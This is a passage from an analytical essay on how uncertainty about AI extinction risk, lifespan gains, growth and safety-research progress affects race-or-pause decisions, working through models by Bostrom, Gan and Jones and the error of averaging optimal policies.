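Current forecasts are far below 1,400 years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected US life expectancy, now 79 years, to be 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The ten-year difference is half the gain in Bostrom's 60-year case.

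Trends without AI are even less encouraging. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* projects that even if future reductions in mortality were twice as large as expected, life expectancy would rise by 0.32 years for each successive birth year between 1939 and 2000, compared with 0.46 for people born between 1900 and 1938. Deaths at young ages are already so rare that preventing more of them would add little to life expectancy.

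These forecasts make the 60-year case more plausible than the 1,400-year case, but a median doesn't show how likely the experts think extreme outcomes are. Someone who expects launching to add ten years to Bostrom's 40 has a cutoff of 20% under his undiscounted rule. If they also assign a 1% probability to 1,400 years, the cutoff rises to 37%. Extreme lifespans therefore affect the result much more than extreme growth does at γ = 2.

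The size of the gap also depends on how AI lowers mortality. *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* describes a standard demographic measure of how strongly life expectancy responds when death rates change by the same proportion at every age. The measure equals 1 when death rates are the same at all ages, and halving them doubles life expectancy only in that case. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so halving them at all ages would give a person about the same risk as someone eight years younger and add roughly eight years of life.

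Suppose AI is equally likely to cut death rates by 90% or to leave them unchanged. If ageing continues, so that death rates still rise with age, life expectancy increases by about 27 years or not at all. The average gain is 13 years, compared with 7 at the mean death rate. If death rates instead stayed constant with age and life expectancy started at 80 years, it would rise to 800 years or stay at 80. The average would be 440 years, compared with 145 at the mean death rate. The gap is therefore very large only if treatments stop ageing itself, as Bostrom assumes, rather than only improving treatment for diseases of old age.

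### Longer lives without superintelligence

Lifespan under a pause is uncertain too. Bostrom notes that a breakthrough against ageing could come from weaker AI or from ordinary medicine, so people would lose less by waiting for a safer launch. Suppose there is a 10% chance of achieving a life expectancy of 1,400 years whether or not anyone launches superintelligence. Life expectancy without superintelligence then rises from 40 years to 176, although calculating it from the mean death rate would give only 44. If superintelligence adds an independent 50% chance of reaching 1,400 years, life expectancy with it is 797 years. The cutoff for acceptable risk falls from 94.5% to 78%.

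## Uncertain safety progress: what a pause buys on average

A pause in AI development makes the eventual launch safer only if researchers reduce the risk in the meantime, and nobody knows how fast they would do so. For a pause of fixed length, this uncertainty raises the average risk remaining at the end, which favours racing. But the uncertainty can either shorten or lengthen the best pause.

### When to launch

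Bostrom extends his model of people alive today to a choice of launch date. They still have 40 years left on average without a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, so the death rates m₀ and m₁ are 2.5% and about 0.07% a year. Launching after t years kills everyone with probability

p₀ · exp(−rt),

where p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate of safety progress. The average number of years that people have left is then

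(1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀ · exp(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

If p₀ is 20% and r is 0.2, the risk at first falls by 4 percentage points a year. Each point is worth 14 years of life expectancy, so a year's delay gains about 56. During that year 2.5% of people die, and each of them loses an 80% chance of another 1,400 years, which costs about 28. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at first. But the reductions in risk get smaller while people keep dying at the same rate, and eventually the deaths cost more than the added safety gains. The best launch date is

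t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or today if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. Equivalently, the planner should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). For r = 0.2 that threshold is 10.8%. Reaching it takes 3.1 years from a risk of 20% and 10.9 years from a risk of 95%.

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. For an initial risk of 20%, Bostrom finds that people should launch at once if the risk falls by 1% a year or less. They should wait 8 months if it falls by 10% a year, 2.6 years at 50%, 1.3 years at 90% and 9.5 months at 99%. The deaths during a year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety when progress is slow, and little risk remains after a short wait when progress is fast. By his formula, the longest wait for an initial risk of 20% is 3.3 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 24% a year. For an initial risk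 of 95%, the longest wait is about 32 years, when the risk falls by 0.6% a year.

In a simpler model that Bostrom summarizes, the planner cares only whether humanity survives, not how many people die of ordinary causes during the wait. The downside of waiting is then the background risk of extinction from other sources, such as engineered pathogens. If that risk is m a year, the planner should launch once the AI risk has fallen to m/(m + r). With m = 0.1% and r = 0.1, the threshold is about 1%, and reaching it from 20% takes 30 years. With the same r, the optimal wait in Bostrom's own model is three and a half months.

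### Average progress and average risk

These results treat r as known. Suppose instead that the initial risk is 20% and that r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, so safety research either achieves nothing or cuts the risk by a third each year. After a five-year pause, the risk is either still 20% or down to 2.7%, an average of 11.4%. Using the mean rate of 0.2 would give only 7.4%.

The gap arises because the remaining risk is convex in r, just as the probability of survival is convex in a constant hazard. Uncertainty about r therefore raises the average remaining risk, whereas uncertainty about the hazard raises the average probability of survival.

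In this example the gap reverses a decision. Launching today gives people an average of 1,120 more years. At the mean rate of progress, launching after five years gives 1,149, so the pause looks worthwhile. Averaging over the two possible rates gives 1,100 for the same pause, so launching today is better. A pause of 1.7 years is better than either, at 1,141.

The average risk also falls more and more slowly, even though r is constant in each possible world. It starts falling at 20% a year, but after five years almost all of the remaining risk is in the world where research achieves nothing, so the average is falling at less than 5% a year. Extending a pause therefore reduces risk by less than the first few years of average progress suggest.

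After a three-month pause, the gap hardly matters. The average risk is 19.05%, against 19.02% at the mean rate, because exp(−rt) is almost a straight line when rt is small. The size of the gap depends on how much progress researchers could make over the whole pause, which can be a lot even if the pause is short. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months and then at 25% a year for another year, which reduces a 20% risk to 10.5%. If the rates are equally likely to be zero or twice as high (on the r scale), the average is 12.7%.

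As with hazards, the uncertainty has to persist to have much effect. If r were 0 or 0.4 independently each year, the average risk after five years would be 8.1%, not 11.4%. A planner would also get 8.1% by averaging the annual reductions for the two rates, 0% and 33%, and compounding the resulting 16.5% over five years. That calculation is correct only if r varies independently from year to year, so it understates the average risk if safety research either works throughout the pause or doesn't work at all.

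If the initial risk p₀ is independent of r, only its mean matters, as with any one-time risk. But the two may well be related, since whatever makes advanced AI hard to control probably also slows safety research. Suppose p₀ is 10% in the world where r is 0.4 and 30% in the world where r is 0. The average risk after five years is then 15.7%, more than twice the plug-in figure of 7.4%. If the more dangerous world instead had the faster progress, the average would be 7.0%.

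### The best length of a pause

A Jensen gap can make a given pause less valuable without making the best pause shorter, because the best length depends on the gain from waiting slightly longer. The table gives the best delay in years for three beliefs about r, each with a mean of 0.2. The figures come from averaging Bostrom's expected years of life over the possible rates and then choosing one launch date.

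| Initial risk | r is 0.2 for certain | r is 0.1 or 0.3 | r is 0 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 10.9 | 11.3 | 7.0 |

The main gain from waiting is the speed at which the risk is falling, p₀ · r · exp(−rt). Its second derivative with respect to r has the same sign as rt − 2. Early in a pause, when rt is below 2, the gain is concave in r, so uncertainty about r lowers the average gain. Later, the gain is convex and uncertainty raises the average.

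Three years into a pause that starts at 20% risk, the risk is falling by 2.2 percentage points a year if r is 0.2, but by an average of 2.0 if r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Twenty years into a pause that starts at 95% risk, the figures are 0.35 and 0.68. By then, fast progress would have nearly eliminated the risk, but slow progress would have left a substantial risk that further research can reduce.

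A smaller term, p₀ · m₀ · exp(−rt), moves the switch to an earlier date. It arises because people who die before the launch lose less if the launch would probably have killed them anyway, and it is convex in r throughout. With both terms included, uncertainty between r = 0.1 and r = 0.3 shortens the best pause if it would otherwise last less than 9.6 years, and lengthens it if it would last longer. At r = 0.2, the best pause is 9.6 years when the initial risk is 73%, so this uncertainty favours an earlier launch when the risk is below 73%.

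In the last column of the table, the best pause is shorter even at 95%. Research there may achieve nothing at all, in which case waiting doesn't help. A pause helps only in the fast world, where most of the work is soon done, so extending it adds little.

Discounting future years at 3% lengthens these pauses but doesn't change the pattern. When r could be either 0.1 or 0.3, the best delay falls from 3.7 to 3.3 years at an initial risk of 20% and rises from 11.5 to 12.7 years at 95%.

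The planner who cares only about humanity's survival waits much longer, so uncertainty favours a longer pause even at moderate risks. With an initial risk of 20% and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the best delay rises from 30 to 34 years if r could be either 0.05 or 0.15 instead of being known to be 0.1. Two planners with the same beliefs about safety research can therefore respond to uncertainty in opposite directions, depending on how heavily they count deaths during the pause.

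A small error in the length of the pause reduces life expectancy only slightly. At an initial risk of 20%, a planner who waits 3.1 years when r is 0.1 or 0.3 loses about half a year of life expectancy out of 1,153. If r is 0 or 0.4, the same wait loses about ten years out of 1,141.

All these delays assume that the planner chooses a date in advance and keeps to it, but safety tests during the pause could show how well the research is going.

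### A lower bound in place of an average

Gan asks what a regulator can promise when the productivity of safety research is unknown. In his model, a lab divides its growing computing power among customers, research into stronger models and safety research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard of every later model by exp(−S). For a given plan, S is proportional to the productivity of safety research, a, so exp(−S) is convex in a, just as exp(−rt) is convex in r.

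The regulator promises to keep the hazard at or below about 4.9% a month for the whole industry, or 1.6% for each of three companies. It also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Gan requires both promises to hold at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, so the regulator needs a lower bound on a, which Gan describes as "not an average or a forecast".

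The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example". The 75% risk applies to 18 months of full-speed development, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. Outside assessors who capped each company's risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. The deadline is based on the group's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

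Gan converts these judgments into a productivity by treating the 40% outcome as the result of a 12-month pause at the start. A month of safety research at its usual scale must then remove 8.3% of all later hazard, a level Gan calls a = 1. Gan infers this figure from an example because nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) treats the 75% as the upper end of a range and 25% as the lower case. A lower figure reduces the hazard and the matching ceiling in proportion, so it doesn't change the productivity the regulator needs.

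Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At a = 1, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If a is below 17.2/30 = 0.57, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

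Gan's plan, learn-then-replay, needs a to be at least 0.69. The lab does only safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At a = 0.69 this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed and a = 1. It is not known whether any plan works when a is between 0.57 and 0.69.

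Customers get no AI services for the first 30 months. They lose all of the services' value over two years but only 13% over five, because services grow so fast that most of the five-year value comes in the later years. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below 1 could use a version with 7.5 months of learning, which reduces the five-year loss to 4.1%. But that version leaves a risk of about 8%, because it has no safety margin at a = 1.

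### What the bound changes

Suppose *a* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, so its mean is 1. Gan reports that learn-then-replay leaves a 2% risk at *a* = 1. The other figures in this table follow from his equations.

| Productivity a | Risk at full speed | Risk under learn-then-replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 22% |
| 1 | 75% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 0.7% |
| Average of 0.5 and 1.5 | 72% | 11% |

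Using mean productivity understates the risk under the plan by a factor of more than five. It also overstates how much the plan lowers the risk, which is 73 percentage points at mean productivity but 61 on average. A regulator who wants the lowest average risk would still choose the plan. But one who has to guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline can't do so with any plan, because 0.5 is below 0.57.

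The bound also doesn't depend on probabilities. If a is 0.5 with a probability of 1% and otherwise 1, the average risk under the plan is 2.2%, hardly more than if a were certain to be 1. But the guarantee still fails, as it does when the two productivities are equally likely. A higher upper end doesn't help either. Like other worst-case rules, this one has no Jensen gap because it involves no averaging. A mean-preserving spread matters only if it lowers the bottom of the range.

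Research into the productivity of safety work is therefore useful for an average whenever it shifts the probabilities, but useful for a guarantee only if it rules out the lowest values. Ruling them out can be very valuable, since raising the bound from 0.69 to 1 cuts the five-year cost to customers by more than two-thirds.

A regulator could also keep the ceiling and let the delay vary. In one version, companies slow down just enough to stay under the ceiling. This takes 12 months of delay at a = 1, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 at a quarter. The time needed is convex in a, so the Jensen gap affects the length of the delay instead of the risk. The minimum time to comply is 17.2/a months, which is 17.2 months at a = 1 but averages 23 months if a is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. China's assumed catch-up time does not increase when safety research is less productive.

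Rules that fix the use of computing power have the opposite effect, because they make the schedule predictable and leave the risk uncertain. Slowing down can even be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. In Bostrom's model, an unproductive pause does not change the launch risk. In Gan's, the AI models already in use remain dangerous, so spending longer at each stage adds risk. When safety research has zero productivity, requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their AI research with models that are 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late in development, when the models are most dangerous.

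A 12-month pause at the start, by contrast, lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The early models carry little hazard, and the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later spends less time at the dangerous stages. This result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how fast the lab makes it. If rapid catch-up is itself more dangerous, an unproductive early pause could raise the risk too.

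## Averaging best policies is not finding the best policy

Economists often deal with uncertain inputs through a kind of Monte Carlo analysis in which they draw many sets of values at random, find the best policy for each draw and average those policies. The resulting policy can be worse than doing nothing, because the method averages policies instead of welfare. Using the whole distribution of each input, rather than only its mean, doesn't prevent this error.

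The best policy under uncertainty is the one with the highest expected welfare. To find it, a modeller averages each candidate policy's welfare across all draws and picks the candidate with the highest average. Two other policies can be mistaken for it. One is the policy that would be best if every input equalled its mean, and the other is the average of the policies that are best in each draw.

### Forty years or none

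In the first model by Jones, with log utility and 10% growth, running AI for T years raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 6 + 0.1T. The best run ends when this value reaches g/δ, so its length in years is

T* = 1/δ − 60.

At a hazard of 1% a year, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. At 2%, the formula gives a negative number, so the best choice is never to run the AI.

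Suppose the two hazards are equally likely. The table shows the results for a planner who must choose one run length without knowing which hazard is true. The figures follow from Jones's formulas. Expected welfare is utility per year, counting extinction as zero, and today's level is 6.

| Rule for choosing the run | Length in years | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never run the AI | 0 | 6.00 |
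| Average of the two best answers | 20 | 5.96 |
| Best answer at the mean hazard of 1.5% | 6.7 | 6.035 |
| Highest expected welfare | 7.5 | 6.036 |

A 20-year run raises welfare to 6.55 if the hazard is 1% but lowers it to 5.36 if the hazard is 2%. On average, it is equivalent to a permanent 4% cut in everyone's consumption, and any run longer than about 16 years is worse than none. The 7.5-year run is equivalent to a permanent 3.7% rise in consumption. It is slightly longer than the best run at the mean hazard because survival is convex in the hazard.

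The average answer is too long partly because 1/δ is convex, so the low hazard lengthens the best run by more than the high hazard shortens it. The floor at zero adds to the error, because a hazard of 2% contributes zero years to the average, as would a hazard of 20%. If runs could have negative lengths, the two answers would be 40 and −10 years, and their average would be 15 instead of 20. If 2% is twice as likely as 1%, the average answer is still 13 years, although the best choice is then not to run the AI at all.

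Averaging fails in the same way at γ = 2, though the stakes are lower. The best runs are 4.5 years and 0 years. Their average, 2.25 years, gives an expected welfare of 5.996, while a run of 0.9 years gives 6.005.

Using the mean hazard works well in these cases because the two hazards are fairly close. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the best run at the mean hazard of 1% is 40 years, but with log utility the longest possible run has the highest expected welfare. Consumption then grows without limit in the safe world, and this gain outweighs the loss of the dangerous world.

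An average of best policies also depends on how the modeller describes a policy. Averaging the number of years in the two best policies gives 20, which multiplies consumption by 7.4. Averaging their consumption levels, 55 times today's level and today's level itself, gives 28 times today's level, which takes 33 years to reach. The average extinction risk in the two best policies is 16%, while a 20-year run carries a risk of 26%. Expected welfare ranks policies the same way whichever description the modeller uses.

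### Jones on safety spending

The difference matters in practice because a well-known estimate of how much to spend on AI safety is an average of best policies. In his 2025 paper on the subject, Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks what share of GDP society should spend on making it safer. A one-time extinction risk arrives after T years. Spending a share s of GDP each year until then reduces it to

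δ(s) = δ₀ · [1 − φ + φ · (1 − ξ)^(Ts)],

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the part of it that money can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that part removed by spending one year's GDP. In the baseline, a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones uses γ = 2 and counts only the lives of people alive today, whose remaining years are worth 180 years of consumption on average. Because they will be older when the risk arrives, and because he discounts the future slightly, the baseline figure falls to about 120.

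For the simulations, he draws each input independently and evenly from a range:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Part that spending can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that part removed by a year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

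At the baseline parameter values, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8%. Jones then solves the model for 10 million random draws of the parameters, and the best shares average 8.1%. The best share is zero in 33.1% of draws, where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it, and at least 1% in 65.1%.

Neither 15.8% nor 8.1% maximizes expected welfare. Finding the share that does requires replacing the benefit of spending slightly more with its average over all the draws. The initial risk, the removable part and the value of life multiply this benefit, so only their means matter, as with a one-time risk. Uncertainty about ξ lowers the best share because further spending adds little if spending is very ineffective, or if it is so effective that the first few per cent of GDP remove most of the danger. With T fixed at ten years, the best share falls from 15.8%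 to about 12%. Varying T over Jones's range as well lowers it to 10.6%.

The 8.1% average is lower still because the best share rises more slowly as the risk grows. Jones reports 8.3% for a risk of 0.5%, 15.8% for 1% and 23.2% for 2%, so each doubling adds roughly the same amount. The average of a concave function like this is less than its value at the average risk.

Averaging the best policies does little harm in this case. Over the full set of ranges, spending the average of the best shares, 8.1%, achieves 97% of the greatest possible expected gain, while spending the best share at the baseline, 15.8%, achieves 90%. The baseline differs slightly from the mean of the ranges because T averages 12.5 years, but the best share at the exact means is still 14.4%. The average of the best policies is therefore closer to the right answer than the best policy at the means, the reverse of the result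 for the 1% and 2% hazards.

### A problem with the units

All of these shares are too high because Jones's calculation mixes two units of time. It measures spending as a share of ten years' GDP but values lives in single years of consumption.

Suppose society spends 1% of GDP for ten years. The cost is a tenth of a year's consumption per person. At the baseline values, this lowers the extinction risk by 0.033 percentage points. Remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is 0.04 years, less than half the cost. The spending looks worthwhile in Jones's formula because the formula counts the cost as a hundredth of a year's consumption. His worked approximation has the same problem, because he calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove the removable risk, then treats that as 60% of GDP in every year of the decade.

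With consistent units, the best share at the baseline is zero, and so is the share that maximizes expected welfare over Jones's ranges. But with T fixed at ten years, some spending is still best in roughly one draw in six. Since the best share can't be negative in any draw, the average of the best shares is above zero. The correction therefore changes the averaging error from an underestimate to an overestimate.

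Safety spending could still be worthwhile, because Jones chose a low range for the risk. With the other ranges unchanged and T at ten years, the share of GDP that maximises expected welfare is at least 1% once the mean risk exceeds about 2.1%, and about 6% at a mean risk of 5%. Jones also considers valuing one future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value of survival and would justify spending about 3% even at a mean risk of 1%.

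Jones's slides from August 2025 keep the original ranges and the 8.1% figure. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the version published as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases it considers. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) describes the result of the 10 million simulations as optimal spending of slightly more than 8% of GDP. That description mistakenly presents the average of the optimal spending levels as the optimal level itself.

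### The same mistake in climate models

Climate economists worked through this problem years earlier. They use models to find the emissions path that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. How much damage warming will do is very uncertain. Many studies drew sets of values for the uncertain inputs, found the best path for each set and reported the average.

Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, call this "in essence, an averaged sensitivity" analysis, because each run settles all uncertainty before its first year. They compared it with the optimal policy in a version of DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, in which the decision maker remains uncertain about the damage from warming. The averaged runs gave the wrong size for the effect of uncertainty and could even give the wrong sign. They could also imply that uncertainty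 justifies a stricter policy as measured by the abatement rate (the share of emissions avoided) but a laxer one as measured by spending on abatement.

*Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty* (Lemoine and Rudik, 2017) describes the reverse contradiction, with a lower abatement rate and higher spending. Suppose, for example, that the cost of abatement is proportional to the square of the abatement rate, and that the best rate is 40% at mean damage, 10% if damage is low and 60% if it is high. The average of the last two rates is 35%, so the best response to uncertainty seems to be less abatement. But their average cost is proportional to (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185, compared with 0.4² = 0.16 at mean damage, so the best response also seems to be more spending. No government could follow both recommendations, because the cost of a 35% rate is proportional to only 0.35² = 0.1225.

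Lemoine and Rudik explain that the error arises because the policymaker inside each run knows how strongly the climate responds to emissions, even though the modeller doesn't. None of the simulated policymakers therefore insures against being wrong. In Lemoine and Rudik's two-period example, the averaged policy for the first period matches the optimal one only under two conditions. The policymaker must respond to the temperature observed later as they would with full knowledge, and marginal utility must fall linearly as consumption rises. Standard utility functions don't meet the second condition. With those functions, people save more for the future when they face more uncertainty, but the simulated policymakers have no such uncertainty and so no reason to save more.

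Lemoine and Rudik don't reject Monte Carlo methods in general. Averaged runs are useful for identifying the inputs a model is most sensitive to. A modeller can also estimate each policy's expected welfare from random draws and then search for the policy with the highest estimate. The 7.5-year run and the 10.6% spending share come from this kind of search. Lemoine and Rudik's remaining objection is that the policymaker commits to the whole plan at the start and can't respond to new evidence. They prefer a rule that sets emissions in each period according to what has happened so far. Such a rule is much harder to find, because the best decision today depends on the best decision in every situation that could arise later.

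### Learning before acting

Averaging the best answers is correct if the planner will learn the truth before acting. In the example with hazards of 1% and 2%, such a planner runs the AI for 40 years or not at all, so the average is 20 years even though the planner never chooses 20. Apart from the problem with units, 8.1% of GDP is a forecast of average spending by a government that will know the risk and the effectiveness of safety work before it sets its budget.

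Knowing the hazard before choosing how long to run the AI raises expected welfare from 6.04 to 6.35. The higher figure is the average of 6.70, from running the AI for 40 years if the hazard is 1%, and 6, from never running it if the hazard is 2%. Relative to never running the AI, it is equivalent to a permanent 42% rise in consumption, compared with 3.7% for the best run chosen without knowing the hazard. Economists call this gain in welfare the value of perfect information, and Lemoine and Rudik note that averaging the *welfare* of the separately optimized runs is a way to calculate it.

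Surviving the first few years of AI is evidence that the hazard is low, but the planner can't use it to improve on the 7.5-year plan. The plan's later years happen only if humanity survives the earlier ones, so the calculation already accounts for that evidence. To do better, the planner needs other evidence, such as a safety test or an accident that doesn't cause extinction.

The chance to learn more can justify waiting when mistakes are irreversible. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are hard to undo. Gan lists the same work, along with a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans, as research on adoption while society is still learning about the harms.

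A planner who is unsure how fast safety research will progress can benefit from learning too. In Bostrom's launch-date model, suppose the initial risk is 20% and the rate of safety progress, r, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The best fixed wait is 1.7 years, which gives people an average of 1,141 more years of life. A planner who knew r would launch immediately if it were 0 and after 3.1 years if it were 0.4. The average of these two waits, 1.6 years, happens to be close to the best fixed wait, but choosing the right wait for each value of r raises the average to 1,172 more years of life.

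Waiting to find out whether research is working is better than committing to a date, as long as the answer comes within about 2.3 years. If it takes a year, waiting gives an average of 1,158 years of life, despite the deaths the delay causes if research turns out to achieve nothing.

### Seven possible risk levels

Real planners will usually learn something, but not everything, about the risk before launching superintelligence. Bostrom models this case with imperfect safety tests. When the first systems capable of superintelligence are ready, the chance that launching them would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and the planner considers all seven levels equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and then more slowly. Each time it has cut the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which a system with a risk of p fails with probability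 p.

After each result, the planner updates the seven probabilities using Bayes' rule, multiplying each risk level's probability by the chance that a system at that level would produce that result, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100%. One result does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems at those levels pass 90% and 80% of the time. But a system with a 95% risk fails repeatedly, so the tests are better at identifying very dangerous systems.

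The solution is a rule for whether to launch or wait, given the date and the test results so far. Bostrom finds it by working backwards from the end of the period in steps of about 18 days. He compares it with the best fixed pause for a planner who starts with the same seven levels but runs no tests. Testing raises expected welfare in every scenario he considers, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by reducing the risk at launch. The percentage gains are small, which he attributes to infrequent, insensitive tests and other assumptions of the model.

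A simpler calculation shows how much such tests might be worth. It uses his seven levels in the basic launch-date model and assumes steady safety progress at a rate of r = 0.2, no discounting, and at most one test, which would take place before the pause begins.

| What the planner does | Wait before launch | Average years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the best waits for the seven levels | 6.1 years | 1,030 |
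| Chooses the best fixed wait | 7.7 years | 1,038 |
| Runs one test, then chooses | 3.0 years after a pass, 10.0 after a fail | 1,071 |
| Learns the true level, then chooses | 0 to 11.1 years | 1,116 |

Expected years of life are linear in the initial risk, so the best fixed wait is the one for a risk of 50%, the mean of the seven levels. The average of the best waits for the individual levels is shorter. A single test lowers the mean risk to 20% if the system passes and raises it to 80% if it fails. That test provides more than two-fifths of the value of knowing the true level.

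A test has no value if no result would change the decision. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching at any risk below 97%. If those are the only two options, the planner would launch whatever the test result, because one failed test raises the mean risk only to 80%. Bostrom points out that the value of testing also depends on whether the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

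## Which way the gaps push a race-or-pause verdict

Expected welfare is plug-in welfare plus the Jensen gap, so the expected welfare of racing minus that of pausing is

(plug-in welfare of racing − plug-in welfare of pausing) + (gap under racing − gap under pausing).

The verdict therefore depends on the net gap, which is the gap under racing minus the gap under pausing. A large gap that both options share cancels, while a much smaller gap can change the verdict if only one option has it.

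### Gaps that cancel

In Jones's single-gamble model, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, suppose the death rate is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, instead of 1% for certain. If the death rate is uncertain only in the world with AI, the Jensen gap is 23 units and the cutoff risk rises from 4.9% to 11%. But the uncertainty may be about medicine in general, so that the death rate is equally uncertain with or without AI. Both options then have a gap of about 23 units, and the cutoff is 4.7%. This is slightly below 4.9% because extinction now forfeits more expected welfare, while AI adds about as much as before.

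Uncertainty about growth cancels less fully, because welfare is much more curved at low growth rates. Uncertainty of one percentage point either way lowers expected welfare by 1.7 units when mean growth is 2%, but by less than 0.1 units when it is 10%. If the same unknown one-point shift affects growth with or without AI, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 5.3%, which favours racing. Uncertainty about only the growth rate with AI still favours pausing.

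The table lists the direction for each parameter when nothing else is uncertain.

| Uncertain parameter | Where it enters | Curvature of welfare | Sign of the gap | Option favoured | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time risk δ | The factor (1 − δ) | Linear | Zero | Neither | Plug-in welfare uses the mean risk, not the median |
| Hazard rate while AI runs | exp(−δT) | Convex | Positive | Race | The unknown hazard persists from year to year |
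| Hazard rate during a pause | exp(−δT) | Convex | Positive | Pause | The unknown hazard persists, and is high enough to matter |
| Growth with AI | exp(gT), inside the utility function | Concave if γ > 1 | Negative | Pause | Zero at γ = 1, and positive below it |
| Growth without AI | exp(gT), inside the utility function | Concave if γ > 1 | Negative | Race | Zero at γ = 1, and positive below it |
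| Death rate with AI | The discount rate R | Convex | Positive | Race | The modeller averages death rates, not life expectancies |
| Rate of safety progress r | exp(−rt), the share of the risk left after a pause | Concave | Negative | Race | The pause has a fixed length |

The gaps don't all push the verdict in the same direction, so uncertainty doesn't favour either caution or boldness as a general rule. Their sizes matter too, and comparing them requires putting several parameters into one calculation.

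### Three uncertain parameters at once

This calculation uses Jones's formula with γ = 2 and treats the parameters as independent. Pausing gives 325 units of welfare throughout. Beliefs about risk are lognormal with a median of 2% and σ = 1.5, so the mean is 6.2%.

| Beliefs about AI | Risk used | Cutoff risk | Welfare from racing | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 2% (median) | 4.9% | 334.8 | Race |
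| 10% growth, death rate stays at 1% | 6.2% (mean) | 4.9% | 320.6 | Pause |
| Growth of 2% or 18%, death rate stays at 1% | 6.2% | 3.0% | 314.4 | Pause |
| Growth of 2% or 18%, death rate of 0.5% for certain | 6.2% | 27.7% | 422.1 | Race |
| Growth of 2% or 18%, death rate of 0 or 1% | 6.2% | 36.0% | 476.6 | Race |

The verdict changes twice, but neither change comes from a Jensen gap in welfare. It first switches to pausing because the mean risk replaces the median. It switches back to racing because the mean death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which alone raises the cutoff to 27.7%. Uncertainty about mortality then raises the cutoff by another eight percentage points, but it was already far above the risk. A planner who set the risk, growth and mortality to their means would calculate 429.8 units for racing and reach the same final verdict.

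A gap reverses the verdict only when the mean risk lies between the plug-in cutoff and the cutoff from expected welfare. With mortality unchanged, that range is 3.0% to 4.9%, and some plausible beliefs fall within it. If the log odds of the risk are normally distributed with σ = 1.5 and the median risk is 2%, the mean risk is 4.8%. The planner then races if growth is certain to be 10% but pauses if it could be 2% or 18%. The verdict also reverses if the risk is lognormal with the same median and σ = 1, which gives a mean of 3.3%.

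When AI halves mortality on average, the range is 29% to 36%. The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 16.2%, is outside both ranges. Someone who used 16.2% as the extinction risk would pause if AI had no effect on mortality and race if AI halved mortality on average, whether or not they averaged correctly.

The last two rows also assume that only AI can lower the death rate. If medicine had the same even chance of reducing it to zero during a pause, welfare under the pause would average 495.8, the cutoff would fall from 36% to 2.4%, and the planner would again choose to pause. The verdict therefore depends far more on how much of the gain in lifespan requires AI than on how uncertain that gain is.

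Correlation between risk and benefits adds a further term. If W is welfare with AI when humanity survives, then

E[(1 − δ) · W] = (1 − E[δ]) · E[W] − Cov(δ, W),

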